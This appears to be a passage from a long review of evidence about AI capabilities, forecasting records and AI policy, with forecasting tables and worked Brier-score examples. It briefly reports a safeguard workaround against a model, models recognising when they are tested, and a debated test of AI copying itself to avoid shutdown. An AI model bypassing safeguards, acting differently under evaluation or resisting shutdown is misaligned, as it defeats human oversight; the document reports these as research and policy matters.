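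Russell mentioned that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs, a failure that is harder to excuse. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program by slowly surrounding its stones in a loop. The program had all the information it needed but failed to detect the threat, which a human player would have noticed. It could beat any professional who played normally, but it lacked some general idea of when stones are in danger.

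Success is strong evidence of understanding when the problem is new, the model could not have guessed or copied the answer, and it still succeeds after small changes to the question. A famous exam question does not meet the first condition, and the car wash question stopped meeting it soon after it became famous. A new proof is strong evidence because nobody can produce a valid one by matching the style of other proofs.

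Both sides sometimes hold the other's evidence to a stricter standard than their own. If every failure is blamed on performance and every success is credited to competence, no result could count against the models. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed without it. The models Lampinen tested passed such a test, while those Dellibarda Varela tested failed one at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

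Critics often hold models to a standard that people do not meet. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. A model that subtracts the small kiwis from the total makes much the same mistake, but teachers usually conclude that such children have learned to expect a sum in every question, not that they cannot understand arithmetic.

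Models' written reasoning raises the same problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes research in which deleting half of a model's reasoning steps barely affected its results. A group led by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has called on researchers to stop describing these steps as thinking. The finding is a good reason not to trust the written steps as a record of how a model reached its answer, but it is weak evidence that the model did not reason, because people's explanations of themselves fail similar tests. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, though none of them gave its position as a reason.

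### Failed predictions and remaining objections

Some critics argued their case by predicting what a model would be unable to do. In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that the object moves if you push the table, but he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. They can also suggest sensible ways to use sticks against a bear, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not do.

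These failures should lower confidence in the claim that text contains too little information about the physical world. Critics who respond by picking a harder example, without accepting that they were wrong about the old one, are repeating the AI effect. More recently, LeCun said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. This claim isn't tied to a specific task, and developers now do much more than scale models up, so later successes may never show whether it was right.

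A chatbot's good advice on using sticks against a bear does not refute Bender and Koller's central argument. They can reply that today's chatbots have learned from images and human ratings as well as text, or that the advice has meaning only because a reader gives it one. A different objection is that models, however well they perform, need vastly more language than people do to learn. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by about age ten.

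The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, applies even to a computer that makes no mistakes. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside took him for a native speaker. He argued that he would still not understand a word of Chinese, and neither would a computer running the same rules. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, room and rulebook might understand Chinese even if the man does not.

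Lin avoids this dispute by separating functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human understanding, which comes with a body and experience. He thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding in some areas and no human understanding. Searle could accept that description but still refuse to call the functional kind understanding, and he would have no reason to expect worse answers from the models than Lin does.

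## Forecasting records

LeCun's claim about "GPT-5000" is hard to score because he gave neither a date nor a probability. Other people have given both, and their forecasting records are a better test of their understanding of language models than their impressions are.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability p that something will happen. Afterwards, the scorer sets o to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, calculates

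(p − o)²

and averages the result over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. On one set of real-world questions, people with excellent forecasting records scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

Suppose Vera gives each of ten events a 10% chance and Colin gives each a 25% chance. Vera's penalty is 0.81 for each event that happens and 0.01 for each that doesn't, while Colin's penalties are 0.56 and 0.06. Vera's lower forecasts therefore earn a smaller average penalty when few of the events happen. If one of the ten happens, she averages 0.09 and Colin averages 0.11, but if three happen, she averages 0.25 and he averages 0.21.

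### The 2022 tournament

Vera and Colin's percentages are close to those that two real groups gave to recent progress in AI. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% of an earlier tournament on world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

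The participants had given these probabilities to results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
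| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. If these were yes-or-no questions, the specialists' average Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both much worse than answering 50% every time. But the four results are not independent. They all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who had foreseen it would have done well on all four.

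The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and low probabilities score well on those. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

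The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. These expectations made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture. The AI specialists may therefore have done better partly because people tend to be optimistic about their own field, not only because they understood language models.

A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. This result covers all the subjects, so it doesn't show how well the public judged AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The no-change rule's good score must have come from other subjects, because the AI benchmark scores changed a great deal.

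Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, tracked forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and found that both AI specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament does not settle who is right about the distant future.

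### The expert panel

The institute has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. Each month it asks the same people for forecasts about AI and offers prizes for accuracy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The participants were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, which means that many were not AI specialists. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts.

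The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts the researchers compared, and more in 21%. The two groups' forecasts still overlapped a great deal. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. Experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

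AI has already exceeded several forecasts. The median expert expected it to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, had predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast in every group, but models reached 53% a year early.

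Progress on the hardest problems in mathematics surprised people even more. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked its panel about the Millennium Prize Problems in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a solution by 2030. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd notes that more than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed separately in December 2024, had expected such a result in about 2054. A single event can't prove that 20% was a bad estimate, but it is strong evidence against the 2054 forecast.

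The superforecasters have since become less cautious. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For the end of 2026, all three groups' median forecasts of the task length models could handle at that success rate were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

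Estimates of the current figure differ. In October, Todd thought the figure was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year, whereas Naam had already estimated it from benchmarks at 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. Either estimate would make 2037 look far too late.

The participants are not a random sample of experts or the public. The researchers identified about 4,000 experts, but only about 280 of them took part, and others joined through recommendations. In the first round, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. Most of the public participants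 had been especially diligent in earlier studies, so the average American might well do worse.

The wording of a question also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. It later corrected this because the question had asked what the panellists would say in 2030, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could feel sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect a quarter of colleagues to say that it was.

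### Forecasts of use and economic effects

The record only partly supports the common view that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will change the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

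| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

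These forecasters were nearly right about FrontierMath, slightly too optimistic about software repairs, and too pessimistic about security. Their largest mistake about AI was underestimating its revenue by almost half. They overestimated public concern, perhaps because they were so concerned themselves. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

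The panel also underestimated adoption. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, though not how much they gain from it.

Forecasts that AI would soon replace workers have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions, five of which had been resolved by September. The only one of the five that came true was about ability, the gold medal in mathematics. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. An anonymous website chose these examples, so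 they are weak evidence of how often such predictions fail.

Todd judges company leaders more favorably, arguing that people would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This may be a fair rule for some of their technical claims, but he does not score them systematically, and the leaders seldom state probabilities or define success. AI specialists were also too optimistic about METR's developer trial. They predicted that AI would save the developers a lot of time, but the developers were slower when they used it.

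Most of the panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was discussing driverless taxis, which need approval city by city however well they drive.

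The public may expect some effects too early and others too late. Compared with the experts, the public predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up a larger share of new drug sales in 2027 but a smaller share in 2040. Developing a drug takes years, so the experts' lower forecast for 2027 seems reasonable, but nobody can score either forecast yet.

### How a mistaken view of the present distorts a forecast

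A forecaster can misjudge how capable models already are, how fast they will improve, or what a test score means for ordinary work. These mistakes can partly cancel out, so a forecast's error is a poor guide to which of them the forecaster made.

On the panel's question about AI at work, for example, most participants' forecasts were too low because they started from too low a baseline, even though they overestimated growth. They expected people to use AI in about 4% of working time by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. The survey gave the existing level as 2%, so they were expecting use to double. A later version of the same research put the level at 4.1% in November 2024, which means that use grew by only about 40%.

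Forecasts of AI revenue were too low because the survey gave forecasters too low a starting figure and they underestimated growth. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date. Epoch AI calculates that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

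Judging AI by an old chatbot is the same kind of mistake as using an old revenue figure. The length of task that the best models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so a person who pictures the best model of a year ago starts from a task length about ten times too short. If that person expects the right rate of growth, their forecasts will stay a year behind.

Errors in the assumed rate of progress compound over time. Suppose two people agree that models can do one-hour tasks today, but one expects that length to double every seven months and the other every 3.6 months. Their forecasts for one year from now are 3.3 hours and 10 hours. For two years from now, they are 11 hours and 102 hours.

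Todd says this is partly why his own forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that, when a benchmark is new, a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters can also overestimate progress. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, about 25 percentage points too high. Only 15 people had taken part, but their forecasts show that an interest in AI does not always make people too cautious.

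The link between test scores and work is the hardest to get right. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, used METR's time horizons to estimate when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method's weaknesses "huge". They did not know what length of task an AI would need to complete before it could replace the engineers, or whether any length would be enough. Two forecasters who agreed on every future benchmark score could still differ by years on that date.

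### The revisions of November 2026

The same group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, changes that took eight months in the scenario took about a year in reality. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

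AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the researchers now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update changed little.

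METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. AI's effect on the pace of progress was the factor they had been most wrong about, and they had lowered their estimate of it a year before.

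All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Kokotajlo, who previously expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

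The revision is large for one based mainly on a single estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall acceleration. At 1.3, AI's share would multiply the pace by only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so their conclusion does not depend on a single model. But some of those methods rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps them.

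Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to the news site Nextgov/FCW (November 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further revisions, along with the views of many sceptics. Many of these people were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

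The expert panel gave much later dates in the spring. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came at all. The definition was demanding, since the AI had to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. But definitions alone don't explain a difference of more than 20 years.

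The laboratories give different accounts of how much AI speeds up their research. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate.

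These accounts are compatible because OpenAI was counting completed tasks and Google DeepMind was measuring the pace of progress. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes coding four times as fast. The project then takes 70% of the original time, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. If the researchers were already waiting for computers to run their experiments, faster coding might not help.

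Google DeepMind's position has also shifted. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have had newer evidence, or he may have been counting help that does not show up as a faster overall trend.

The forecasts for 2027 will soon be testable, but they will be harder to score than a mathematics benchmark. For example, a company could value an AI above all its human researchers and still keep every one of them.

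## Policy and attempts to reach agreement

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone can check the forecasts for 2027. Some people fear that voters who underrate AI will not ask for protection from it. This looks doubtful, because most of the public already wants regulation. Others fear that officials who overrate AI will spend public money because of companies' promises, and there is some evidence for this.

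### Public support for regulation

In its Public Record survey, Anthropic found that 71% of Americans thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts, the most trusted group. At least half of all respondents therefore wanted the government involved but did not trust it to make these decisions.

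"Involved" is a vague word, and support was weaker for specific measures. A majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role in only two of eight policy areas, privacy and child safety.

About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in private life. They trusted AI companies more than other respondents did, and were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved, almost the same share as in the whole population, so people with very different experience of AI can want much the same rules.

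People may support the same rule for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks a program can't judge job applicants and someone who thinks it will soon replace recruiters could both want employers to disclose that they use one. Support for regulation therefore doesn't reliably indicate how capable people think AI is.

Fewer than two in ten Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, according to an Annenberg survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a survey of nine countries, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. Americans and Britons also used chatbots less. In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) argues that this looks more like scepticism than ignorance, since the media in both countries discuss AI constantly.

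### What officials believe

Surveys of American officials cover how they use AI more than what they think it can do. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said that AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%). Axios suggests that this difference could affect how lawmakers understand and regulate AI, but that is a guess, and the results for heavy users in Anthropic's survey give some reason to doubt it.

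Legislators can use AI without knowing how to regulate it. In a March poll of 40 members of Ohio's legislature, most said they used AI in their work and that it made them more efficient. They were still unsure how to regulate it, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

Local officials' support for AI regulation rose significantly between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) predicts further increases as AI advances. But public concern about AI also grew in that period, so officials may have been responding to voters rather than forming a higher opinion of the technology.

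In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026. More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*), and the number of signatories later passed 200. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that she took the idea from the heads of American technology companies and that it had reached official policy, citing the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence.

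The passage shows that such claims reached a policy document, but not that they changed a decision. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, but the amount of ordinary AI Europeans already use could be enough to explain that goal.

The mathematical problems AI solved in 2026 make von der Leyen's forecast look more accurate than the letter might suggest, though "human reasoning" is too vague to score. The scientists' objection to her source still stands, because executives who profit from a prediction are unreliable sources for it even when it comes true.

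### The order to withdraw Fable 5

In June 2026, a disputed claim about capability led to a government order within days. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched both off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

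The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the workaround had unlocked nothing special. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstrated in the report.

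Accounts of the talks also conflict. David Sacks, until recently the administration's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a person briefed on Amodei's side of the talks denied this.

Technically expert companies were on both sides of this dispute, so it was not a disagreement between specialists and lay people. They disagreed less about what the model had done than about what an attacker gained from it, which depends on what the attacker could already do with other models. Giving weaker models the same task is the right way to test this, but the company that ran the comparison had an interest in the result because it wanted to restore its product.

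The government lifted the order on 30 June, but that doesn't settle who was right. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares and had reasons to avoid a long fight. Officials may have changed their minds about the danger or just accepted the fix. Anthropic says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong, but that doesn't show whether the original workaround was dangerous.

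Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts. People who agree on a rule may therefore still need to agree about capability before they can apply it.

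There was no accepted scale for rating how serious such a workaround is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a workaround on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may commit to ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Governments requested the report after a 2023 summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It makes no policy recommendations.

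Testing the models does not remove the dilemma, because tests can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release scores often overstate how useful a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Evidence also goes out of date. The report, published in February 2026, used research from before December 2025 and said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By spring, METR had measured an 80% success rate for Anthropic's Mythos model on tasks that take a person just over three hours. The two figures may not use the same definition of "reliably", but within months a legislator relying on the first would probably have underestimated the length of tasks agents could complete by a factor of several.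 At the recent rate of progress, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models that can handle tasks about 100 times as long as those its drafters had in mind.

One response is to agree now on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. This avoids the burden of a measure before anyone needs it, but somebody still has to choose the sign. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this problem about proposals to track how far AI research has been automated. Staff opinions and test scores can show that automation is increasing, but not what level is too high.

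### An eight-week argument about risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could bring opponents closer together. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. Everyone in the worried group was a domain expert, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

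In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused the change. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

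Beliefs about AI's capability explain little of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%.

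The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

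Answering a good question can do little to reduce disagreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a worried person's estimate is 20%, and would rise to 25% if METR found these abilities and fall to 17% if it did not. A sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.12% to 1% or fall to 0.07%. A positive finding would raise both estimates but widen the gap from about 20 percentage points to 24, while a negative one would narrow it only to about 17.

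The experiment was small, and its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff of the project's funder and members of the effective altruism movement recommended the worried participants. Still, this kind of stubbornness is common among researchers who work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

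People whose risk estimates differ this much can still agree on some policies. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept the rule if it costs less than 2% of what the catastrophe would cost, and someone who puts it at 0.12% should accept it if it costs less than 0.012%. Both would support a rule costing 0.01%, but only the first would support one costing 1%. The second might still accept the more expensive rule if it also reduced fraud or protected privacy.

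### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read publications of April 2025 set out opposing views of where AI is heading. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, each generation of models builds a better one in less time than the last took. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world greatly, but over decades, because organisations take time to adopt a technology and because AI needs feedback from real use to improve. They think people will still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI.

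That November, these five published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted from conversations with them. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply, and that nothing would be normal if it arrived within a decade. They thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

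They interpret those benchmarks differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a superhuman score on software repairs is weak evidence of whether AI can replace a software engineer. The others accept a gap between scores and useful work but think it is smaller.

Even predictions that the opponents agreed on could be wrong. All five expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but by May 2026 an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. They may not have been thinking of mathematics, however.

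The agreement on policy looks more likely to last, partly because the two sides have different reasons for it. All five want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues worry that a company could automate its research in secret and produce rapidly improving AI before anyone outside could react. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would lead to superintelligence, but they think outsiders need to know about safety incidents and test results in any case.

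The two sides have much less reason to agree on slowing research down. In 2026, Lifland and others proposed capping the computing power that companies may use for research into AI capabilities, and requiring a delay before companies use a new model for AI research. The delay could be very valuable if automated research is about to accelerate sharply, but if the outside world limits the pace of AI progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, it would hold up useful work and prevent little harm. Their original essay warned that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. On the other side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments should give "speculative" risks a low priority.

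### Which remedies have evidence behind them

People often recommend trying the latest models to correct mistaken opinions of AI, and this would at least correct a view based on an old chatbot. But the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed even after using it, and nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment on whether using a frontier agent improves people's judgement.

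Short explanations seem to do little to change specialists' minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts read brief arguments about AI risk, and their beliefs did not change significantly. Politicians may respond more to each other. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, has briefed more than 140 lawmakers. Its report, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says recruiting became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who began introducing colleagues. ControlAI is describing its own success, and lawmakers can back its campaign without holding any particular opinion of current models. But participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also found it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their minds. Following trusted colleagues saves time, but it can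 spread mistakes as well as corrections.

There is somewhat better evidence that demonstrations help people reach agreement. The sceptics in that project were seldom persuaded by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. They may not do so in practice, and the dispute over Fable 5 shows that a demonstration can fail to settle a disagreement when the two sides have not agreed what to compare it with.

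Independent testing bodies could make such comparisons, and the public trusts independent experts nearly three times as much as AI companies. But these bodies need good tests. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argues that a strong score on a test should be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It says this will probably require harder and more relevant tasks, testers who try to draw out a model's full abilities, and close work with domain specialists.

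Kapoor and Narayanan have begun testing agents on long, realistic projects, an approach introduced in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). A later test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

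With only two papers, the result is tentative. People who expect rapid automation can cite the engineering in support of their view, and people who don't can cite the unanswered questions. No one who wrote *AI 2027* was among the researchers, so the test did not commit them to any interpretation.

A test would be more persuasive if both sides wrote down their forecasts beforehand. Suppose one side gives a 70% chance that agents will answer such a question by the end of 2027 and the other gives 10%. Success would favour the first side by 7 to 1, and failure would favour the second by 3 to 1. An official who initially gave each side a 50% chance of being right should raise the first side's chance to about 88% after a success, or lower it to 25% after a failure.

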